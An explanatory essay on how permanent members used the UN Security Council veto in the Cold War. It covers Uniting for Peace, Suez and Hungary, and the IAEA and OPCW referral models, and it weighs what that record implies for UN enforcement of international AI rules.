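# The Security Council veto in the Cold War as a warning about UN enforcement of AI rules

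## What the veto is and how it was used in the Cold War

The United Nations Security Council has primary responsibility for international peace and security. The UN's member states elect ten of its fifteen members for two-year terms, and the other five hold permanent seats: China, France, Russia (until 1991 the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. A permanent member can defeat any proposal on a matter of substance by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members vote in favour. This power is called the veto, although the word does not appear in the UN Charter, the treaty that founded the organisation in 1945.

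During the Cold War, the permanent members used the veto often enough to keep the Council out of most conflicts in which they had a stake. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) governance now cite that record as a reason to doubt that a UN body could enforce AI rules against a great power. How well the record supports this doubt depends on what the veto allows and how states used it.

### The voting rule

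Article 27 of the Charter divides the Council's decisions into procedural ones and all others. A procedural decision needs the votes of any nine members. Under Article 27(3), every other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Until 1965 the Council had eleven members and the threshold was seven.

A negative vote by a permanent member therefore counts as a veto only if the proposal would otherwise have passed. On 30 October 2026, Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara, and the Council then voted on a Russian draft, which received three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions. Lederer (2026) reported in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* that the United States did not need its veto because the Russian draft fell short of nine votes. A state with enough friends on the Council can block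 many proposals without ever appearing in the veto statistics, and the United States was in exactly that position in the early Cold War.

The veto does not apply to procedural matters such as the agenda and invitations to speak, so a permanent member cannot stop the Council from discussing a subject. In September 2026, Russia objected to the agenda item for a meeting on Iran sanctions. The meeting went ahead, and Russia and China had to veto the draft resolution itself (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026).

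At the San Francisco conference of 1945, which drew up the Charter, the great powers declared that the veto also applied to deciding whether a matter was procedural. This allowed a "double veto", in which a permanent member first blocked a draft from being treated as procedural and then vetoed the draft itself. The best-known example came on 24 May 1948. After Communists took power in Czechoslovakia that February, Chile brought the matter to the Council, and a draft proposed a subcommittee to hear evidence. The Council voted first on whether to treat the draft as procedural. Eight members voted yes, France abstained, and the Soviet Union and Ukraine (a Soviet republic with its own UN seat) voted no. The Soviet vote made the draft a matter of substance. The Council then voted nine to two in favour of the draft, and the Soviet Union vetoed it. SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and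 proposed amendments* (2025), a table on the website that Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws use to update their handbook on Council procedure, records these votes. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*, the UN library's running list of vetoes, marks similar preliminary votes over Spain in 1946 and Greece in 1947. Neither list has one after 1948.

An abstention by a permanent member does not block a decision. Read literally, "concurring votes" would require all five permanent members to vote yes, but the Council has treated abstentions this way since 1946, and the International Court of Justice accepted the practice in 1971. A permanent member can therefore signal its dislike of a decision and still let it pass.

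Article 27(3) also requires Council members, including permanent ones, to abstain from votes under Chapter VI of the Charter, which concerns peaceful settlement, when they are party to the dispute. This duty does not extend to Chapter VII, under which the Council can order or authorise enforcement measures (sanctions or military action). A permanent member accused of aggression can therefore veto sanctions against itself, even though it must abstain on a call for mediation.

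The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from Council decisions under Chapter VI, but not under Chapter VII. In March 1947 the Council voted on a British complaint that Albania had known of the mines that damaged two British warships in the Corfu Channel. Ten of the eleven members voted, and Britain abstained as a party to the dispute. In October 1948 France, Britain and the United States brought the Soviet blockade of Berlin to the Council as a threat to the peace, the term used in Chapter VII, and all eleven members voted, including the four powers that occupied the city. Even the duty to abstain under Chapter VI soon lapsed in practice. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, mentions eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, and sixteen failures to abstain between 1952 and 1990,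 a figure it takes from the legal scholar Enrico Milano.

The veto matters more because no other UN body can do the Council's work. All UN members agree under Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions, so a sanctions resolution under Chapter VII binds even states that voted against it or were not on the Council. The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote and none has a veto, can debate the same crises, but on peace and security it can only make recommendations to states, which are free to ignore them.

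### The founding bargain

The three main wartime allies, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, agreed on the voting rule at Yalta in February 1945. They had in mind the UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, which the United States had never joined and where any council member could block a decision. The Yalta formula limited the power to block to the states whose participation the UN could not do without. These great powers would also have to supply most of the troops for any military action, and other governments accepted that a state should be able to stop an operation in which its own forces might have to fight.

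The sponsoring governments at San Francisco (China, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, with France later in support) said in a joint statement that the permanent members could not be expected to "assume the obligation to act in so serious a matter" based on a decision they had not agreed to. Security Council Report also describes a second reason for the veto, which was to let the great powers check one another before a dispute over UN action became a conflict between them. On this view, the system works as its founders intended when a resolution against a great power is vetoed, since the alternative might be a UN war against that power.

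Some smaller states objected that the arrangement violated the equality of sovereign states, and others that a fixed list of permanent members would tie the organisation to the balance of power of 1945. They fought hardest against extending the veto to peaceful settlement, which did not require great powers to send troops, but they lost on that too. Senator Tom Connally of the US delegation told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would have to add, "We tore up the Charter!" He then tore up his copy of the draft.

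Article 108 of the UN Charter makes the veto hard to remove. An amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Each of the five can therefore block any reform of the veto by not ratifying it. An amendment can still succeed when most of the permanent members do not support it at first. In 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from eleven seats to fifteen, leaving the veto unchanged. The Republic of China was the only permanent member to vote in favor, but all five had ratified the amendment by 1965.

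### The Soviet vetoes

The first veto fell on 16 February 1946, when the Council was still meeting in London. Syria and Lebanon had asked for the withdrawal of British and French troops from their territory, and an American draft resolution expressed confidence that the troops would leave as soon as practicable. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, voted against it because he wanted stronger language. Britain and France, as parties to the dispute, did not vote. They announced that they would carry out the failed resolution, and the troops were gone by the end of the year.

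The Soviet Union cast four more vetoes in June 1946 over Spain, whose dictator, Francisco Franco, had been close to the Axis powers. Moscow again objected that the proposals were too weak. It wanted the Council itself to call for a break in diplomatic relations, while most members preferred to pass the question to the General Assembly. In these early vetoes, the Soviet Union was using its only means of influence over the text on a Council with a Western majority, rather than shielding its own side from UN action.

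In 1947 the Council considered evidence that Albania, Bulgaria and Yugoslavia were helping communist guerrillas in the Greek civil war, and the Soviet Union cast five vetoes in under two months. The last two, on 15 September, stopped the Council from asking the General Assembly to take over the dispute. The Council's majority then removed the item from its agenda, a procedural step that no member could veto, which left the Assembly free to act. In October 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a compromise draft resolution that would have ended the Berlin blockade and opened talks on the city's currency. The blockade lasted until May 1949, when the four powers reached a settlement that had begun with private talks between the American and Soviet delegates to the UN.

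The nickname "Mr. Nyet", from the Russian for "no", dates from these years. It stuck to Andrei Gromyko, who represented the Soviet Union at the UN from 1946 to 1948 and later served as foreign minister for 28 years. Western diplomats and journalists also used it for Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister at the time, and some accounts say Gromyko inherited it from him. Neither man cast the first veto, but Gromyko cast most of the early Soviet vetoes while he was at the UN.

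Nearly half of the Soviet vetoes blocked applications for UN membership rather than action on a conflict. Most of the applicants were states that Moscow expected to vote with the West. The Soviet Union turned away Italy, Portugal, Ireland and Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) several times each. On 13 December 1955 alone, it cast fifteen vetoes in a quarrel over a package of new members, thirteen on applicants and two on amendments. Twelve of those thirteen applicants joined the UN the next day, after the two sides agreed on a smaller package.

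The Soviet Union's vetoes of resolutions on its own use of force did the most to shape the Council's reputation. It cast them over Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in January 1980. On Afghanistan, thirteen members voted in favour and only the German Democratic Republic joined the Soviet Union in voting against. Under Article 27, the Soviet vote was enough to block the resolution, however large the majority.

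### The Western vetoes and the turn of the 1960s

France was the first Western state to cast a veto. By SCProcedure's count, it did so in June 1946, when it joined the Soviet Union in one of the preliminary votes on Spain. Its next veto, on 25 August 1947, was more typical. The Netherlands was fighting to keep its colony in Indonesia, and the Soviet Union proposed that a commission of Council members supervise the ceasefire there. Seven members voted in favour, enough to pass the proposal without a veto, but France had its own colonies to consider and voted no. Britain cast its first vetoes alongside France on 30 October 1956, over Suez.

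The United States cast no vetoes until 17 March 1970, when it joined Britain in vetoing a draft resolution on Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), where a white minority government had declared independence from Britain in 1965. From then on, the United States used the veto more than any other permanent member. The law professor Michael Scharf, whose periods Security Council Report adopts, divides the Cold War at 1966 for this reason, and the running numbers in SCProcedure's table support this division. The last column below brings the totals up to 30 October 2026.

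| Permanent member | 1946–65 | 1966–89 | All vetoes to 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 101 | 13 | 158 |
| United States | 0 | 67 | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| France | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| China | 1 | 2 | 23 |
| Total | 109 | 123 | 323 |

Scharf attributes this to the change in the UN's membership. The Assembly leaned towards the West in the first period. Decolonisation then brought in dozens of African and Asian states, with different views on colonial rule, South Africa and Israel. The Assembly has no say in the Council's votes, but it elects the Council's non-permanent members, and the enlargement of 1965 gave Africa and Asia half of the elected seats.

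The Council's enlargement from eleven members to fifteen also made it harder to defeat a draft without a veto. When a draft needed seven votes out of eleven, any five members could defeat it by withholding their support. The United States, Britain, France and the Republic of China (the government on Taiwan, which held the Chinese seat until October 1971) needed only one more member to join them. When a draft needed nine votes out of fifteen, it took seven members to defeat it, so the four needed three more. After the People's Republic took over the Chinese seat, the remaining three needed four more. The United States had previously defeated drafts it opposed without a veto, but it had to use one once such drafts reached nine votes. The absence of American vetoes before 1970 is therefore poor evidence of American restraint.

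Of the 67 American vetoes in the table from 1970 to 1989, 28 concerned Israel and its neighbours and 20 concerned southern Africa. Between 1974 and 1981, France, Britain and the United States together vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and on Namibia, which South Africa occupied. All three had strong economic ties with South Africa, and they argued that punishing its government would delay the end of apartheid. Britain vetoed seven drafts on Southern Rhodesia, five of them alone.

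The United States cast seven more vetoes on complaints that Nicaragua had brought against it. It also vetoed resolutions on its invasions of Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989. Britain and France joined the veto on Panama, and neither has cast one since. So four of the five permanent members used the veto during the Cold War to block a resolution on their own military action. China, the exception, hardly used it.

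### Why the counts differ

Any count of vetoes needs a date and a source. SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), dated 7 April 2026, lists 320 vetoes on 265 proposals: 156 by the Soviet Union and Russia, 94 by the United States, 30 by Britain, 22 by China and 18 by France. The joint veto by Russia and China of 17 September 2026, on the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Iran, and Russia's veto on Western Sahara six weeks later bring the total to 323. Security Council Report also counts 320, but only to the end of 2025. The two totals match by coincidence, because Security Council Report includes two vetoes on the choice of a Secretary-General, cast in private meetings whose records do not name the voters, while SCProcedure omits those two and includes two that China and Russia cast in April 2026.

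The discrepancy over the Soviet Union is larger. SCProcedure attributes 114 vetoes to it, 51 of them on membership. Security Council Report counts 96 in the Cold War, 37 of them on membership, although it draws its data from SCProcedure's table. Different end dates cannot explain the gap, because the Soviet Union cast its last veto in February 1984. The most likely cause is that the UN library's list, which is based on an official UN document for those years, omits the fifteen vetoes the Soviet Union cast on 13 December 1955. Without them, the Soviet total falls to 99 and the membership total to 36. These are close to Security Council Report's figures but don't match them, so there must be some other difference.

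Counting conventions add to the uncertainty. When the Soviet Union voted down three paragraphs of a draft on Spain and then the whole draft, SCProcedure counted one veto, but another compiler might count four.

Vetoes of membership applications are best left out when judging how the veto affected peace and security. Excluding them, the Soviet Union cast 63 vetoes during the Cold War and the United States 61, according to SCProcedure's figures. The familiar view that the Soviet Union was obstructive and the United States patient rests largely on membership applications and on the years when the United States could win without a veto.

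### Deadlock without total paralysis

The Council adopted 646 resolutions between 1946 and the end of 1989, while vetoes blocked 193 proposals. It sent peacekeepers to Cyprus, Sinai and Lebanon, among other places, with the consent of the host governments. The pace was slow, at about fifteen resolutions a year. By comparison, the Council adopted 589 resolutions in the decade from 2014 to 2023, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

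A count of vetoes also misses proposals that nobody put to a vote because a veto was certain. Security Council Report considers the threat no less effective than the veto. Its example from 2026 is a draft on clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz, which apparently had 138 co-sponsors and never reached a vote because China and Russia had objected. The American war in Vietnam, one of the longest of the period, is missing from the veto tables for a similar reason, since no draft on it came to a vote.

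Enforcement measures were rare, and the Council created only two sanctions regimes during the Cold War. In December 1966 it imposed mandatory sanctions on Southern Rhodesia, including an arms embargo, and in May 1968 it extended them to almost all trade. France and the Soviet Union abstained on the 1966 resolution, which would have failed if the Council had read "concurring votes" literally. In November 1977 the Council imposed a mandatory arms embargo on South Africa.

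The South African case shows how the veto could shape a decision as well as prevent one. On 31 October 1977 France, Britain and the United States vetoed three drafts that called for wider measures against the country. Four days later the Council unanimously adopted the arms embargo, which was as much as the three would accept. Britain had acted similarly over Rhodesia, asking for sanctions itself but vetoing proposals that went further than it wanted. Neither South Africa nor Rhodesia was a permanent member or had one willing to protect it from every penalty.

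## Two ways round the veto: Korea and Uniting for Peace

The Security Council once backed a war against a state supported by a permanent member. In the summer of 1950 it supported the defence of South Korea against North Korea, a Soviet ally, while the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings and could not cast a veto. After he returned, the United States turned to the General Assembly, which adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution that November.

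### The Soviet boycott and the Korea resolutions

The boycott began with a dispute about China. The Communists had won the Chinese civil war in 1949, but the Nationalist government on Taiwan still held China's seat. On 13 January 1950 the Council voted down a Soviet motion to exclude the Nationalist delegate, Tsiang Tingfu. The Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, walked out and said he would stay away as long as Tsiang sat there. The Soviet Union also announced that it would not recognise anything the Council decided in the meantime. In March the Council adopted a resolution on Kashmir without the Soviet Union, so Moscow knew well before the Korean War that its absence did not stop the Council's work.

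North Korea invaded the South on 25 June. The same day the Council adopted resolution 82 by nine votes to none, with Yugoslavia abstaining. It found that the attack was a breach of the peace and called for an end to the fighting and a North Korean withdrawal to the 38th parallel. Two days later, in resolution 83, it recommended that UN members give South Korea the help it needed to repel the attack. According to the official record of the UN Security Council (1950), the vote was seven to one, just enough to pass, with Yugoslavia against and Egypt and India not taking part. On 7 July, in *Security Council resolution 84* (1950), the Council recommended that states place their troops under a unified command led by the United States, asked Washington to name the commander, and allowed the force to fly the UN flag. Seven voted in favour and three abstained.

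Resolutions 83 and 84 were recommendations and did not order any state to fight. The Council had no troops of its own because states had never made the agreements to supply them under Article 43 of the Charter. President Harry Truman had announced American air and naval support for South Korea some hours before the vote on resolution 83. The Council added a UN mandate, which made it easier for fifteen other states to send combat troops.

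The Soviet Union called the resolutions illegal. In a cablegram of 29 June, which the United Nations circulated, it argued that resolution 83 had only six valid votes because Tsiang had no right to vote for China. It also argued that Article 27 required the votes of all five permanent members, and that two of them, the Soviet Union and the real China, had been absent. In another statement, which the European history archive CVCE reproduces, it claimed that the Council could take no decision with legal force without Communist China.

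The argument about Tsiang was weak, because the Council had settled in January who held the seat. The argument about absence was better, and the Council's practice on abstentions did not settle it, since a member that abstains has attended the meeting and chosen not to vote no. But Article 28 of the Charter counts against the Soviet reading, because it requires every Council member to be represented at all times. If an absence could block a decision, a permanent member could stop the Council by breaking its own duty to attend.

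Malik returned on 1 August, when the Soviet Union began its month presiding over the Council. The Council had decided on 25 June to invite a South Korean representative to the table. According to a complaint in the Council's record, Malik refused to carry out that decision or to rule on a point of order about it. On 6 September the Soviet Union vetoed an American draft that condemned North Korea's continued defiance of the UN, and it vetoed two more drafts on the war by the end of November.

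No later UN body could count on a similar opportunity. It arose because a Soviet protest about one subject happened to overlap with a war about another, and the protest harmed the Soviet Union far more than it helped. A permanent member that dislikes a decision loses nothing by attending and voting against it. The Soviet Union did not repeat the boycott, and no permanent member since has stayed away from a vote on enforcement measures that it wanted to stop.

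### How Uniting for Peace works

United Nations University's *Origin of Uniting for Peace* (2024) recounts that Malik's month as president convinced American officials that the Council would do nothing more on Korea. On 20 September US Secretary of State Dean Acheson put a plan to the General Assembly, where the United States could rely on a large majority. Under it, the Assembly could recommend collective action whenever a veto stopped the Council, and would have observers and troops ready for the purpose. The Assembly adopted the plan on 3 November 1950 by 52 votes to 5. The Soviet Union and its allies voted against, and India and Argentina abstained.

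The UN General Assembly's *Uniting for peace* (1950) applies only when the Security Council has failed to act on a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression "because of lack of unanimity of the permanent members". Most scholars think the threat of a veto is enough, though some insist on an actual one. Either the Council or a majority of UN members can then call an emergency special session of the Assembly. In the Council this counts as a procedural decision, so no permanent member can veto it. The Assembly meets within 24 hours, which mattered in 1950, when it sat only from mid-September to mid-December. It can then recommend collective measures by a two-thirds majority, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

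The procedure also dealt with Article 12 of the Charter, which bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Council is handling it. Neither obstacle matters much today, since the Assembly meets all year and regularly discusses subjects that are also before the Council. United Nations University's *Uniting for Peace* (2024) stresses that the resolution gave the Assembly no new powers. An emergency special session can recommend only what an ordinary session could.

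The resolution's practical measures achieved little. It set up a Peace Observation Commission of fourteen states, including all five permanent members, to report from places where tension threatened the peace. The commission could enter a country only with that country's consent. Its only field assignment was in the Balkans, where it sent observers at Greece's request from 1952 to 1954. When Thailand asked for observers in 1954, the Soviet Union vetoed the proposal in the Council. The resolution also set up a Collective Measures Committee to study how states could act together, which stopped work after its third report, in 1954. The resolution asked every member to keep trained units ready for UN service, but hardly any government set troops aside.

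The Assembly has recommended force under the procedure only once, again over Korea. China had entered the war in late 1950. In January 1951 the Council unanimously removed Korea from its agenda, and on 1 February the Assembly found that China had committed aggression and called on states to assist the UN action. American-led forces had already been fighting the Chinese for months, and scholars still disagree about whether the Assembly authorised anything new or merely endorsed what the Council had recommended in 1950. Security Council Report also notes that some lawyers think the Assembly may urge states to defend a victim of attack, which the Charter already permits, but cannot legalise force that the Charter forbids.

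### The dispute over who pays

The International Court of Justice defined the Assembly's limits in 1962, in a case about peacekeeping costs. The Assembly had created a peacekeeping force for Egypt in 1956 and had backed the Council's operation in the Congo in 1960, after a Soviet veto. It charged the costs of both to all members. The Soviet Union refused to pay for either, arguing that only the Council could set up such forces and decide how to finance them. France refused to pay for the Congo operation. The Assembly asked the Court whether these costs were expenses of the organisation, which every member must help to cover.

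The Court answered yes, by nine votes to five, in *Certain Expenses*. It reasoned that the Council's responsibility for peace is "primary" and therefore not exclusive. The Assembly may act as well as debate, and it may send a mission to a country that agrees to receive one. But the Court reserved coercion for the Council. Gaston (2026) states in *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session* that the Assembly should refer any matter that requires coercive or mandatory action back to the Council. An Assembly resolution on AI would be subject to the same limit.

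The Soviet Union and France still refused to pay. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member that falls two years behind with its contributions loses its vote in the Assembly, and by 1964 the Soviet Union was that far behind. The United States demanded that the Assembly apply the rule. Most members feared that the Soviet Union would leave the UN, so the Assembly put off the question by avoiding formal votes throughout its 1964–65 session. In August 1965 the United States dropped its demand. Although the Court had ruled in its favour and the Charter prescribed the penalty, the Assembly did not take away a great power's vote.

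### Suez and Hungary

In the autumn of 1956 the Security Council used the Uniting for Peace procedure twice within a week. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October under a secret plan with Britain and France, which wanted to regain control of the Suez Canal. The next day Britain and France vetoed two drafts calling for Israel to withdraw, one American and one Soviet. On 31 October the Council called the first emergency special session of the General Assembly, despite British and French votes against it, and on 2 November the Assembly demanded a ceasefire by 64 votes to 5. On 4 November Soviet troops moved to crush the uprising in Hungary. The Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution on Hungary and voted against a second emergency special session, but could not block the session. That same day the Assembly called on the Soviet Union to withdraw, by 50 votes to 8 with 15 abstentions.

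Security Council Report's *Security Council Deadlocks and Uniting for Peace* (2013) compares the two cases. The Assembly adopted seven resolutions on Suez and five on Hungary. Britain and France stopped fighting at midnight on 6 November and had left Egypt by 22 December, but Soviet troops stayed in Hungary until 1991. The Soviet-installed Hungarian government turned away UN observers. For about six years the Assembly declined to approve the credentials of Hungary's delegates, but they kept their seats and votes.

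Money explains much of the difference. The invasion set off a run on the pound, and Britain needed help from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to defend it. The United States would not support a loan until Britain agreed to leave Egypt, and it also held back emergency oil supplies. Britain announced its withdrawal on 3 December, and a week later the IMF approved 1.3 billion dollars in support. France had arranged its own IMF credit before the invasion, but it could not carry on alone. The Soviet Union did not depend on the United States for money or oil, and President Dwight Eisenhower was unwilling to risk a nuclear war over Hungary.

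The procedure therefore had the same force in both cases. Britain gave way because another great power was able to put pressure on it and chose to do so. No state was both able and willing to do the same to the Soviet Union over Hungary.

The comparison cannot show that the Assembly's votes on Suez were useless. The United States might have pressed its allies less hard, or less openly, without a large majority behind it. The Assembly also created the UN Emergency Force, the first armed UN peacekeeping force, whose arrival gave Britain and France a way to leave without handing the canal zone directly to Egypt. The two cases also differed in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of a UN resolution. Britain's government faced a divided public, and the Soviet Union had threatened Britain and France with rockets. In Hungary, Soviet leaders saw the country as part of their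 own defences and had largely crushed the uprising within a week.

### The procedure since 1956

There have been only eleven emergency special sessions, seven called by the Council and four by UN members. In 1971 the Council also referred the war between India and Pakistan to the Assembly, which was already sitting, so no special session was needed. The Soviet Union had voted against the procedure in 1950, but in 1967 it made the first request through the Assembly, over the Six-Day War. All four sessions that members called concerned Israel or South African rule in Namibia, subjects on which Western states were on the defensive. Since 1980 the Assembly has tended to adjourn these sessions and reconvene them when members ask. The tenth, on the Palestinian territories, has been open since 1997.

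After Hungary, the Assembly twice more used an emergency special session to tell Moscow to withdraw from a country it had invaded. In January 1980 it called for the "immediate, unconditional and total withdrawal" of foreign troops from Afghanistan, and the last Soviet soldiers left in February 1989. The eleventh such session followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russia vetoed a draft resolution in the Security Council, and the Council then referred the matter to the Assembly for the first time in forty years. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw. In October, 143 states condemned Russia's attempted annexation of Ukrainian regions. Russia did not comply with either resolution.

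Support for Ukraine's resolutions later fell. In February 2025, only 93 states voted for its resolution on the war, and the United States joined Russia in voting against it. The Assembly met again in December 2025 to demand the return of Ukrainian children, and in February 2026, four years into the full-scale war, to call for a ceasefire.

A second procedure now exists alongside Uniting for Peace. In April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the General Assembly adopted a proposal led by Liechtenstein and co-sponsored by the United States, Britain and France. It requires the Assembly's president to convene a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless an emergency special session is already dealing with the subject. The states that cast the veto may speak first. They don't have to explain themselves, but up to the end of 2025 all of them had spoken. Ian Johnstone, a legal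 scholar quoted by Security Council Report, sees the procedure's value in forcing governments to defend important decisions in public.

The debates have rarely led to further action. The Assembly held two in its session from September 2025 to September 2026, one on an American veto over Gaza and one on a Russian and Chinese veto over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Gaston finds that neither produced a resolution, although delegates proposed steps that the Assembly has often taken before, such as asking the Secretary-General to mediate. Gaston considers this failure itself a missed opportunity.

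The vetoes of autumn 2026 on the Iran experts and on Western Sahara stopped UN work already under way. The sanctions on Iran stayed in force without the experts (Lederer, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). In the Assembly's debate on 1 October, China defended its vote and blamed the United States for the impasse. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, conceded that the debates "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action" (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). Russia's veto on Western Sahara ended a 35-year UN mission, and the Assembly debated that veto on 10 and 11 November. Gaston, in *Beyond the Veto*, argues that the Assembly could continue the mission's most important functions on its own authority. Under the Court's 1962 opinion, it would still need consent to deploy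 a mission.

### Whether Assembly votes make sanctions easier

Defenders of the Assembly reply that compliance is the wrong test, because a large vote isolates the violator and assures governments that sanctions will look legitimate. The best Cold War evidence again comes from Korea. In May 1951 the Assembly recommended an embargo on arms and strategic goods for China, with no votes against, and Britain and other American allies tightened their export controls. China was a major power allied with the Soviet Union, although its Communist government did not yet hold the Chinese seat or its veto. But the embargo did not end the war, and the United States had imposed a stricter one five months earlier.

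South Africa is the longest case. In 1962 the Assembly first asked states to boycott South African goods and break off diplomatic relations, and in 1974 it barred the country's delegation from taking part in its work. South Africa's main trading partners ignored the boycott for more than two decades, until the US Congress passed broad sanctions in 1986. The Assembly's annual condemnations probably helped the campaigners who pressed for those sanctions, though nobody can say how much. In 1982 the Assembly asked members to cut trade and diplomatic ties with Israel over its annexation of the Golan Heights, and Israel's main partners ignored the request.

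On Ukraine, the Assembly achieved most where it did not need Russia's cooperation. In April 2022 it suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council, whose members it elects. In November 2022 it recommended a register of the damage caused by the invasion, and six months later the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation outside the UN, set one up in The Hague. The Assembly had taken a similar step in 2016, after repeated vetoes blocked the Security Council on Syria, by creating a body to collect evidence of war crimes for later trials. None of these measures forced a state to change course, but the register and the Syria body kept records that a veto could not erase.

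The link between the Assembly's votes on Ukraine and the sanctions on Russia is weaker. The United States, the European Union and Britain announced their first major sanctions, including measures against Russia's central bank, before the Assembly voted on 2 March 2022. Most of the 141 states that supported the resolution, among them Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, imposed no comparable sanctions afterwards.

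## The argument that a veto-bound body could not enforce AI rules

The doubt about UN enforcement of AI rules rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Binding rules on AI need someone able to punish a state that breaks them.
2. In the UN system only the Security Council can order such punishment. Inspection agencies can find a violation, but then they have to refer the case to the Council.
3. The two states with the most advanced AI, the United States and China, are permanent members of the Council.
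4. A permanent member vetoes measures against itself or against a state it protects.

If all four hold, UN enforcement stops short of the states whose AI matters most.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to making the whole argument. It draws lessons for AI from five international arrangements for technologies with both civilian and military uses. Two of them rely on inspection agencies, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for nuclear material and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The paper says both agencies "can only report violations to the UN Security Council" and gives Syria as a case where this led to deadlock. It also calls the United States and China the two leading AI powers, but in a passage about seats and voting rights, and it leaves open how far an AI body should depend on the Council.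 *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) uses the cases of Iran and Syria to argue that enforcement often depends on what the great powers want.

A third work, *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), makes the point only in passing. It argues that universities, funders and researchers should have a veto over military uses of their work. An appendix on nuclear weapons says that states with a Council veto "can shield themselves or allies from referral and sanctions". The same appendix contradicts this by also saying that sanctions followed violations automatically and that no single state could shield a violator.

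None of these works uses the Council's Cold War vetoes. Wasil and his colleagues take their evidence on the Council from after 2000. Wasil himself mentions the Cold War as a time of cooperation, citing President Reagan's "trust but verify" approach to nuclear deals with the Soviet Union and a group of Chinese and Western scientists who credit coordination with helping to avert nuclear catastrophe. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021) draw lessons for AI from the early Cold War, but they study the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. This is a missed opportunity, because the Cold War offers better evidence that permanent members shield themselves. The vetoes over Hungary, Suez, Grenada and Panama protected the states that cast them, whereas Russia's vetoes over Syria protected an ally.

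### How the IAEA and the OPCW refer cases

IAEA inspectors report to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors, which can report a state to the Security Council if it concludes that the state has broken its obligations. No state has a veto on the Board, so Sahoo and colleagues are wrong that a permanent member can block a referral. A permanent member can use its veto only afterwards, when the Council decides whether to act. In February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran, with Russia and China in favour.

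The OPCW has somewhat more power of its own, beyond referring cases to the Security Council. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another at twelve hours' notice, and only a three-quarters majority of the agency's 41-member Executive Council can stop it. The conference of all members can suspend a violator's rights, recommend sanctions and take serious cases to the Security Council. In April 2021 it suspended Syria's voting rights in the organisation, a mild penalty for using chemical weapons.

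Iran is the best example of a referral that led to action. An opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002, the IAEA's Board referred the case to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed the first binding sanctions that December. After negotiations, Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its programme and accept close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. In 2018 the United States left the agreement and reimposed its own sanctions, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran then began to break the limits. The United States did not need a veto to leave the agreement, and no UN body could penalise it for leaving.

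The nuclear system has never had to deal with a violation by a permanent member. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to keep nuclear weapons, the same five that hold permanent seats on the Security Council. Only the other parties have to put all their nuclear material under IAEA inspection. Under an AI agreement that bound the United States and China, the referral model would therefore have to work against permanent members as well.

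The bans on chemical and biological weapons do bind the permanent members, but enforcement has been poor. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. The OPCW considered the evidence "insufficiently substantiated" and opened no investigation, so Russia never needed its veto. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations among the treaty's members or complain to the Security Council. The Soviet Union ran a secret programme with more than 50,000 staff from 1973, and no state complained to the Council. Russia made the first complaint in October 2022, accusing the United States of running military biological work in Ukraine, after a consultative meeting it had called ended without agreement. In the Council, only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain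 and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

### The vetoes over Syria and North Korea

Syria joined the chemical weapons ban in 2013, after a deal between the United States and Russia. The Council unanimously decided to impose Chapter VII measures if Syria broke its obligations. Two years later, again unanimously, it set up a joint team with the OPCW to establish who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several.

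Russia then used its veto five times on the subject in 2017. On 28 February, Russia and China blocked sanctions on Syrian officials and organisations. On 12 April, Russia blocked a draft that condemned the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun and told Syria to cooperate with investigators. In October and November it blocked three attempts to extend the joint team's mandate, and the team had to close. The Council's 2013 promise had not obliged any member to vote for sanctions. A clause in an AI treaty saying that the Council "will" act against violators would have the same weakness.

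Investigations of chemical attacks continued despite the vetoes. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the agency name those responsible, and its new team later blamed the Syrian air force. The OPCW could do this because its authority comes from its own treaty, whereas the joint team had depended on the Council for its mandate.

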